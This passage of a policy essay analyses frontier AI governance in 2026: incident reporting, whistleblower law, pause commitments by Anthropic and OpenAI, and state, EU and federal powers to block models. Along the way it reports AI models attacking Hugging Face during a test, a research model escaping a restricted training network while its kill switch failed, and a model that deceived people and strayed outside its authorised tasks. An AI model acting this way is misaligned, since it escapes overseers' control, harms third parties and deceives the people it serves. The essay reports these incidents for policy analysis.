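The EU takes a similar approach in aviation, where *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) says the sole purpose of reporting is to prevent accidents, "not to attribute blame or liability". Frontier AI developers have only part of this protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, reporting a serious incident in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The US states don't offer developers immunity in return for a report. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue the company under the state's act. Developers may therefore hesitate to report for the same reason pilots did in 1975.

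Full immunity would be a mistake, though. A pilot who reports an error has usually risked their own life too, while an AI company may have saved money by taking the risk. A better rule would bar penalties based on a prompt and honest report, but allow them for any negligence behind the incident if officials can prove it from other evidence.

Aviation also has independent investigators. After a serious accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records. It can't fine the airline or ground its aircraft, and lawsuits for damages can't use its report as evidence, which makes it easier for witnesses to be candid. Under EU rules, too, identifying the causes of an accident doesn't imply fault or legal liability. No comparable body investigates frontier AI incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and a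 group of outside investigators published the details, but SB 53 wouldn't have required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate.

The investigators then publish an accident report that explains the sequence of events and recommends changes, so airlines that had nothing to do with the crash can learn from it. California's anonymised totals don't give AI companies this kind of detail. Some secrecy is more justified in AI, since a published method for getting past a filter can be copied within minutes. But an investigator could withhold the method and still explain that, for example, a test environment had an internet connection nobody had checked. That explanation might have helped Anthropic and Irregular as well as OpenAI.

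Reporting systems are only one reason flying has become far safer since the 1970s. Better engines, navigation and training helped, and after the 1974 crash the regulator required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots about approaching ground. Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas a failure inside an AI company may leave traces only in logs that the company alone can read. Frontier AI therefore depends even more on people who are willing to report.

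### Reports on internal use

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, and one of them had not been released. The state laws have a separate channel for risks from internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, the company can choose the other schedule and only has to tell the Office of Emergency Services in writing, while New York's office has to agree to it.

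These summaries could warn officials before anyone is harmed, which the incident reports rarely do. For example, if OpenAI had assessed the chance of its hacking tests reaching real networks and causing a catastrophe, the summary should have mentioned it. But the summaries only cover the company's own assessments, so they won't include a danger the company never considered. In California, only officials with a specific need to know can read the summaries, and the public can't request them.

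### Employees who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The second ground lets them report a danger even when the company has broken no rule.

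The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. If a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

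But many of the people who might notice a problem don't qualify. An engineer who maintains the test networks but isn't responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct and may not cover a danger that is legal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies, and the California State Assembly's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025) records that contractors lost their protection. The act doesn't protect outside evaluators either, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An evaluator that reports its client to the state could lose access to the client's models.

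Illinois copied the definition of a covered employee and added the state's emergency management agency to the authorities employees can report to. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in a summary that the Illinois act also protects contractors, but the text published by the Illinois General Assembly mentions only employees. The act creates no private right to sue and doesn't list retaliation among the breaches it penalises, so an employee who faced retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

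In the EU, the Code treats a ban on retaliation and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy as signs of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. In California and Illinois, the rules specific to frontier AI don't protect an employee who goes to the press, even if officials have ignored the employee's report.

### A hotline between the United States and China

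An incident hotline between the United States and China would have a different purpose, to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese state bank instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from an American company's systems. If OpenAI had taken as long to explain it as it did with Hugging Face, they would have had ten days without an explanation in which to decide how to respond. With a hotline, American officials could have told them within hours that it was an accident, what the agents had been trying to do and whether they had stopped.

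For that to work, the American government has to know about the incident first. No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report such incidents, and California may pass its reports to Washington but doesn't have to. The Chinese government would also need a reason to believe the explanation, since a real attacker could claim it was an accident. It would also have to take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

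## When companies have said they would pause, and when they did

Work that leads to an incident may continue after the incident is reported to officials. A pause criterion is meant to stop that work. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, but withdrew it in February 2026. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic still halted training or held back models several times, usually without a published rule requiring them to.

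### The parts of a pause criterion

A promise to "pause if the risks become too great" commits a company to almost nothing, because the company can always decide that the risks are not too great yet. A usable criterion has to specify what triggers the pause, which activity stops, who decides, and what ends it. Larch's developer might write:

*If a test for the biological threshold is positive or unclear, we stop training within 24 hours. The head of security decides how to read the result, and the chief executive cannot overrule that decision. Training resumes when an outside team has confirmed that the stricter security works.*

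Without the words "or unclear", the company could keep training for months while its staff argued about an ambiguous score. But the trigger depends on a test of what Larch can do, so it wouldn't apply if Larch scored low and then broke out of its test environment. A complete criterion also needs a trigger for incidents.

The word "training" is also too vague, because a company can stop pre-training its next model and use the same chips for reinforcement learning on its current one. A company can also hold back a release while its staff use the model every day, but this doesn't reduce the risk that the model will be stolen or escape.

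When companies say they would pause, they most often leave unspecified how the pause would end. Outsiders can easily check a pause of set length, but it may end before the company has fixed anything. A pause that lasts until the company has solved the problem avoids this, but the people who judge the solution will face more pressure each week to approve it. Larch's criterion therefore gives the final check to an outside team.

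The promise that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 was clear about the activity, since they would neither develop nor release a model whose risks they could not keep below a limit. But each company was to set its own limit, and the promise left open who would decide and what would allow work to resume. The companies' own frameworks fill in more of the detail:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
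|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model past the automated-research threshold, plus clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk | A model at "High" or "Critical" without adequate safeguards | A model at a capability threshold without an adequate safety case |
| What stops | Development and release, "as needed" | "High": release. "Critical": further development too | Release, and large-scale internal use if the model could automate AI research |
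| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What ends it | A strong safety argument, safeguards that match competitors', or loss of the lead | Safeguards that the leadership considers sufficient | Approval of the safety case |

Google DeepMind's rule mainly controls release and provides little guidance on when training should stop. OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models comes closest to a full pause criterion, because it covers development and doesn't depend on which company is ahead. OpenAI can still relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. At all three companies, insiders decide when a pause starts and ends.

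### How Anthropic's promise weakened and then ended

Anthropic's first policy, which took effect in 2023, was much stricter. It barred the company from training or releasing a model without the safeguards for that model's level of danger, whatever its rivals did. The only exception was the "extreme emergency" described earlier.

The first policy also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic aimed to set off the warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level in effective compute, and to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that narrowly avoided the warning and then grew fourfold would have reached

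4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67%

of the dangerous level by the next test, so the company would still have had time to stop.

Over the next two years, Anthropic loosened the trigger. The change log that Anthropic publishes with its policy shows how:

- In October 2024, it replaced the fixed tests and the sixfold margin with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said the science of testing was too immature to predict the right margin. It also turned its threshold for autonomous abilities into a checkpoint, which led to more tests but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards.
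- In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.
- In May 2025, the same month it first switched on its third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. It argued, for example, that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few skilled employees. The 2024 version also strengthened the policy by adding a threshold for AI research. But each revision made it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic should have stopped.

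Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that ambiguous test results had made a weak case for others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. It pointed to RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND considers this standard "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably require help from the national security community. If the old policy had required that standard, Anthropic might have had to pause without being able to meet the conditions for resuming.

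Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but it rejected this because that would have undermined the policy's intent. Openly withdrawing the promise was better, since outsiders can at least see what has changed. But two of the three reasons for the change are weak arguments against pausing. Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguous results by treating them as positive, and an unhelpful government is arguably a reason for a company to rely more on its own rules. The case for the change rests mostly on the safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide alone and on what its rivals would do while it paused.

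### What replaced it

As described earlier, the new policy commits Anthropic to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate research, and to match its competitors if all those with such models have contained the risk.

Both commitments can lapse while the danger stays the same. If Anthropic delays a model because it is in the lead, the delay ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant, even if it still can't argue that the model is safe. The promise to match competitors applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards, so one company without them is enough to release Anthropic from it. Amodei thinks that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, and any delay under the first commitment would probably be short.

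In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances. The current text says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Amodei has gone a little further, writing that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Neither statement has a trigger that an outsider could check, because both depend on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

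Anthropic also reversed its position on marginal risk. In 2023 it refused to count in its favour that other companies would create much of the danger anyway, but it may now go ahead partly for that reason. If it relies on this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. It could therefore report that a model it is selling is dangerous, although its first policy was supposed to prevent such sales.

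### When a lone pause lowers risk, and when it raises it

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Whether that makes a lone pause harmful depends on several assumptions, which can be separated using a small example with illustrative numbers.

Suppose there are only two developers. The careful company's models have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rival's have a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

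1 − (0.96 × 0.90) = 13.6%.

The rival alone would create a risk of 10%, so the careful company's marginal risk is 3.6 percentage points. What happens if the careful company pauses depends on how the rival reacts and on what the pause achieves:

| Scenario | Careful company's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Careful company stops for good; rival doesn't change | 0% | 10% | 10.0% |
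| Careful company stops for good; rival becomes much more dangerous | 0% | 15% | 15.0% |
| Careful company pauses and improves its safeguards; rival becomes somewhat more dangerous | 1% | 12% | 12.9% |
| Careful company pauses and improves its safeguards; rival does the same | 1% | 6% | 6.9% |

A permanent stop raises the total only if it pushes the rival's risk above 13.6%. More generally, if c is the careful company's risk and r is the rival's, a permanent stop backfires when the rival's new risk is higher than

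r + c(1 − r).

The rival's risk could rise because the rival has no safety research to copy, or because it gains the customers and money the careful company has lost. The risk could also fall if the rival feels less need to hurry or comes under pressure to pause too.

By the same formula, the argument for continuing gets weaker as the careful company's own models get more dangerous, which is also when the company is most likely to need a pause. If its risk were 12% instead of 4%, the total risk with both companies running would be 20.8%, and the rival's risk would have to more than double before a permanent stop increased the total risk.

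Some people think that whoever builds a superhuman system first will largely determine the outcome. RogerDearnaley takes roughly this view in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He suggests that Anthropic's leaders might see an 80% chance of success if they move quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. By those estimates, stopping alone would lower the chance of success.

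The same figures can support a short delay, though. If each side has an even chance of being first, the risk of failure is the average of 20% and 40%, or 30%. If the careful company gives up for good, the risk rises to 40%. Now suppose that a delay lowers its chance of being first to 45%, but also cuts its own risk of failure from 20% to 15%. The total risk is then

(0.45 × 15%) + (0.55 × 40%) ≈ 28.8%,

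which is slightly lower than without the delay. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended stop than against a pause of a few weeks with a specific purpose.

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the companies that estimate them have an interest in the answer. Another commenter under the same post guesses that Amodei would put the risk below 1% if his own company got there first. If the leaders of both companies think theirs is the careful one, both will carry on, convinced that they are making the world safer.

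The argument also assumes that the careful company makes its rival safer by staying in the race. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good safety practices to win over staff and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this its main objection, arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A careful company that lost a few months would therefore keep some of its influence, so the risk from its rival should rise less than the argument suggests.

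### The people who relied on the promise

Critics of the February change also object that it betrayed people who had relied on the promise and can't undo the choices they made because of it. An employee may have turned down another job because Anthropic had said it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Members of the public and politicians may have been more willing to let the company build dangerous technology for the same reason.

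Amodei's account of how Anthropic recruits supports part of this complaint. He writes that many people joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't mention the pause commitment, so it is unclear how many joined because of it. But a company that attracts staff with its safety practices should expect them to feel let down when it drops one.

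In Anthropic's defence, its policy was always open to revision, and the company changed it before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't manage. But the personal post mentioned earlier acknowledged that readers could easily miss that the policy could change. Anthropic's commitment not to train a model without adequate safeguards applied only until the next version of the policy.

The change may also make Anthropic's remaining promises less useful. Its commitments about competitors are meant to discourage a race to the bottom, but they can do this only if competitors believe Anthropic will keep them. Anthropic gave competitors a reason to doubt that when it withdrew one promise before keeping it required a sacrifice.

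The two-developer example supports the view of Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, who agreed that there is a collective-action problem but wanted more unconditional promises. Rivals' behaviour may justify refusing an indefinite pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't promise a short one whenever, for example, a model escaped from a test environment.

### The pauses of 2026

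The events of the following months tested what companies would do with and without such promises.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What allowed work to resume | Did a published criterion cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's possible "Critical" hacking ability | Astra work without stricter security; wider release | Different for each task | Meeting the new security requirements | Mostly |
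| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Safer research systems and wider monitoring | Partly |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model's limited access to the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Stronger containment | No |
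| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests | Release planned for October | Shelved | A later version came out in November | No; internal standards |
| Anthropic's next model, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | Pre-training | At least six weeks | The company's satisfaction with its progress | No |
| Anthropic's new advanced models, November | Concern that safety was not keeping pace | General release | In force as of 30 November | Safety measures that keep up with development | No |

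#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra, which is the best example of a published threshold leading to a pause. It had defined "Critical" hacking ability in its framework well before it built the model. A model reaches that level if it can attack well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). OpenAI halted the work as soon as it could no longer rule out this level of ability in Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also postponed the model's wider release.

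OpenAI's halt was narrower than the wording of its 2025 framework might suggest. The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. Parts of the project could continue, or restart as teams moved to the safer systems. This is a reasonable way to apply the rule if the requirements are strong enough, which OpenAI judged for itself.

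Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down further. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that some of the work had already resumed by the time OpenAI announced the pause. The largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

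During the pause, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its models, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. Companies can easily postpone a safeguard that uses this much computing power while training is going well, and a pause gives them a reason to build it. But OpenAI delayed training for this work only after its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, on 11 July.

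Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would mainly affect later ones. 刘 describes online comments from readers who doubted the whole account. They said that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had really secured its systems, and that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. These doubts are hard to settle because, from outside, a safety pause and a failed run both look like a late model.

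#### OpenAI in September

The next pause followed a containment failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the network filters of a restricted training environment, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

A capability threshold might not have caught this. The model had got past a barrier and gained limited internet access, which mattered whatever it scored on tests of hacking or biology. The kill switch also failed, and none of the three frameworks' four parts covers whether a company can actually carry out a stop. By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, it had cut off live internet access during frontier training and built a central system that could stop a job's output within 35 seconds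 of a halt order.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This would reverse the burden of proof in an ordinary pause criterion, which lets training continue until someone shows that a trigger has occurred. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. It also warned that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

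#### A model that OpenAI didn't release

On the same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

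Unlike a pause for new security measures, this decision meant giving up a finished or nearly finished product. It shows that an internal test result can stop a release even when a competitor is close behind. But OpenAI's published thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, and none of them covers a general tendency to deceive. GPT-6.1 failed an internal standard, so outsiders can't tell how badly it failed or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next model. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

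#### Anthropic in November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced several measures that news reports sometimes conflated. It delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported. These two measures still allow the company to use new models internally and to do further work on models it has already trained.

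Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Tying the end of the delay to a condition as well as a date is better than setting a date alone. But there is no public measure of "satisfied", so if training starts in January, outsiders will not be able to tell how much progress Anthropic required.

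The automated-research threshold, which Anthropic had declared met three weeks earlier, didn't require the pause, and Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step.

Amodei called the six-week pause "very substantial", and it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, six weeks is worth about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company doesn't prove that the pause did little financial harm, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its share sale, so it could afford a delay much more easily than when it first promised to pause.

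A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have finished pre-training one group of models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on their later training. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee might expose it. The METR team inside Anthropic could offer a better check if it had access to schedules and records of chip use, which could show whether the company had really planned to start in November and what it did with the computing power instead.

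The delay is also in slight tension with Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Amodei still believes that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but his company has now delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its leaders evidently think that pausing briefly on their own can be worth the lost time. That makes it harder to argue that competition prevents Anthropic from promising such a pause in advance.

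Anthropic has announced one small pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Anthropic has defined what triggers the 14-day pause, which activity stops and how long it lasts, although the company decides which models count. Because the pause ends after a fixed time, Anthropic could start using a model to develop its successor on the fifteenth day even if serious questions about the model's safety remained.

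## Government powers to block or withdraw a model

A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. In the EU, only the European Commission has a legal power designed to take a general-purpose AI model off the market because it is too dangerous. No American law gives any official that power, although in June 2026 the federal government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline by other means.

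Authorities can also stop a model for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks over privacy. Such powers depend on a breach of some other law, and a model could help someone build a weapon without any such breach.

### What the European Commission can order

The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties. It exercises them mainly through its AI Office, and a case can go through four stages:

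1. The Commission requests documents or other information. It must explain the purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending a formal alert.
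3. The AI Office can open a dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.
4. The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The dialogue is optional, so the Commission can move faster in an urgent case. The Act describes the final measures as "requests", but a company that ignores one faces the same maximum fine as for other breaches.

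The Commission can demand safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would still need strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a company could argue that a better filter would have been enough. The company can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision normally stays in force while the case continues.

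The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and the model can stay on the market in the meantime. The Commission has little power over models that never reach the market. According to the Act's preamble, a model used for purely internal processes generally doesn't count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. A recall has limited value for a model that anyone can download, since the developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

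### Why American states can't refuse a release

The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require permission to release a model, although legislators in two of those states tried to ban the most dangerous releases.

California's SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases and required developers to have safety protocols before training began. Developers would have judged the risk themselves rather than applying for a license, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a company that judged wrongly.

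After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its author introduced SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a narrower, "light-touch" approach. Under the July 2025 draft, a developer would have had to publish its reasons for releasing a model if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the committee's amendments to SB 53 required them only to disclose whether they could.

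New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor's amendments removed the ban. In both states, the legislature voted for a ban, the governor blocked it, and the state ended up with a transparency law.

### What the president's orders allow

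Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) set up the classified assessment of hacking ability and the 30-day early access described earlier. Developers can also ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and help choose the trusted partners that receive it before the public does. The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also treats this oversight as voluntary. Under the order alone, a developer could decline to take part and release its model without waiting.

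But that clause limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises. The government can still use powers it already has, and the Commerce Department did so within two weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that a government directive blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by taking both models offline for everyone, days after unveiling them. The department administers US export controls, which can restrict foreigners' access to technology even inside the United States.

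On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI expected to offer the model more widely within weeks and objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That may be formally correct, but a company that has just seen a rival's models go offline has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

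The main problem with this arrangement is that outsiders cannot tell what a company must do to satisfy it. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists says there are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish some. Without published rules, a company that thinks officials have treated it worse than a competitor has little basis for a complaint.

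A second order, signed on 29 September, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could affect which systems later rules cover, but the order creates no procedure for stopping a model. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

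### Three bills in Congress

Congress began with a proposal that relied more on disclosure. On 23 July, representatives including Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the first FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says its requirements included audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and were stricter for larger developers. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it "a visibility bill at heart", but with an emergency power for the government. The bill would also have overridden state laws in three areas. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that senators negotiated a separate draft in September, which would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws.

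By early December there were three bills that would let the government block a model: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
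|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What stops a release | A government decision to block a dangerous model | Lack of approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision that the model is unacceptably dangerous |
| Who decides | Federal government, with the new regulator | Federal government, with the new regulator | Commerce Secretary |
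| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each advanced model | Yes |
| Internal use | The July version's stated purpose covered development as well as deployment | Approval applies to release | Testing before internal use as well |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill; Obernolte is not formally a sponsor | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

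Hashim and colleagues don't compare the bills' rules on burden of proof, deadlines or appeals, but the bills' basic designs partly determine who bears the burden of proof. Suppose Larch's successor gets the same inconclusive score as Larch, 27 of 60 tasks when the limit is 50%. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval until someone resolved the doubt. To block the model under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to decide that a doubtful result was sufficient grounds, without a binding federal standard to cite. Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend on whether the standard required evidence that the model was safe or only a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

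A deadline for government testing can shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory tests by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI didn't finish testing it in time. The Institute concluded that the agency's capacity limits how binding such a test can be.

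American drug law used to have the same weakness. From 1938, a new drug could go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the evidence for the sedative thalidomide. She kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

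Companies can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary, unless Congress provides another route. But a case could take months, and Anthropic released three Mythos models between June and November 2026, so a wrongly blocked model might be obsolete by the time the court ruled. The agency's decision would therefore often settle the matter in practice, which is a good reason to require officials to explain it in writing.

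The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. This power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face for its model's actions.

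None of the three bills is law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The December bills are therefore best understood as starting positions for the next Congress.

### Should a developer need permission?

Some large AI companies now support government testing of models before release. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft wants governments to make this testing mandatory for the most advanced models, because their risks are less understood and governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. The proposal would also let governments restrict a dangerous model's access to computing power. Test results would inform decisions about what may proceed, which leaves open whether every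 release would need formal approval.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They argued that neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were keeping even their own commitments.

Requiring approval before release can also prevent harms that withdrawing a model later cannot undo. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, taking it off the market will not stop the outbreak. Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. The case for approval is therefore strongest for downloadable models and for dangers that can spread quickly.

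#### Slow regulators

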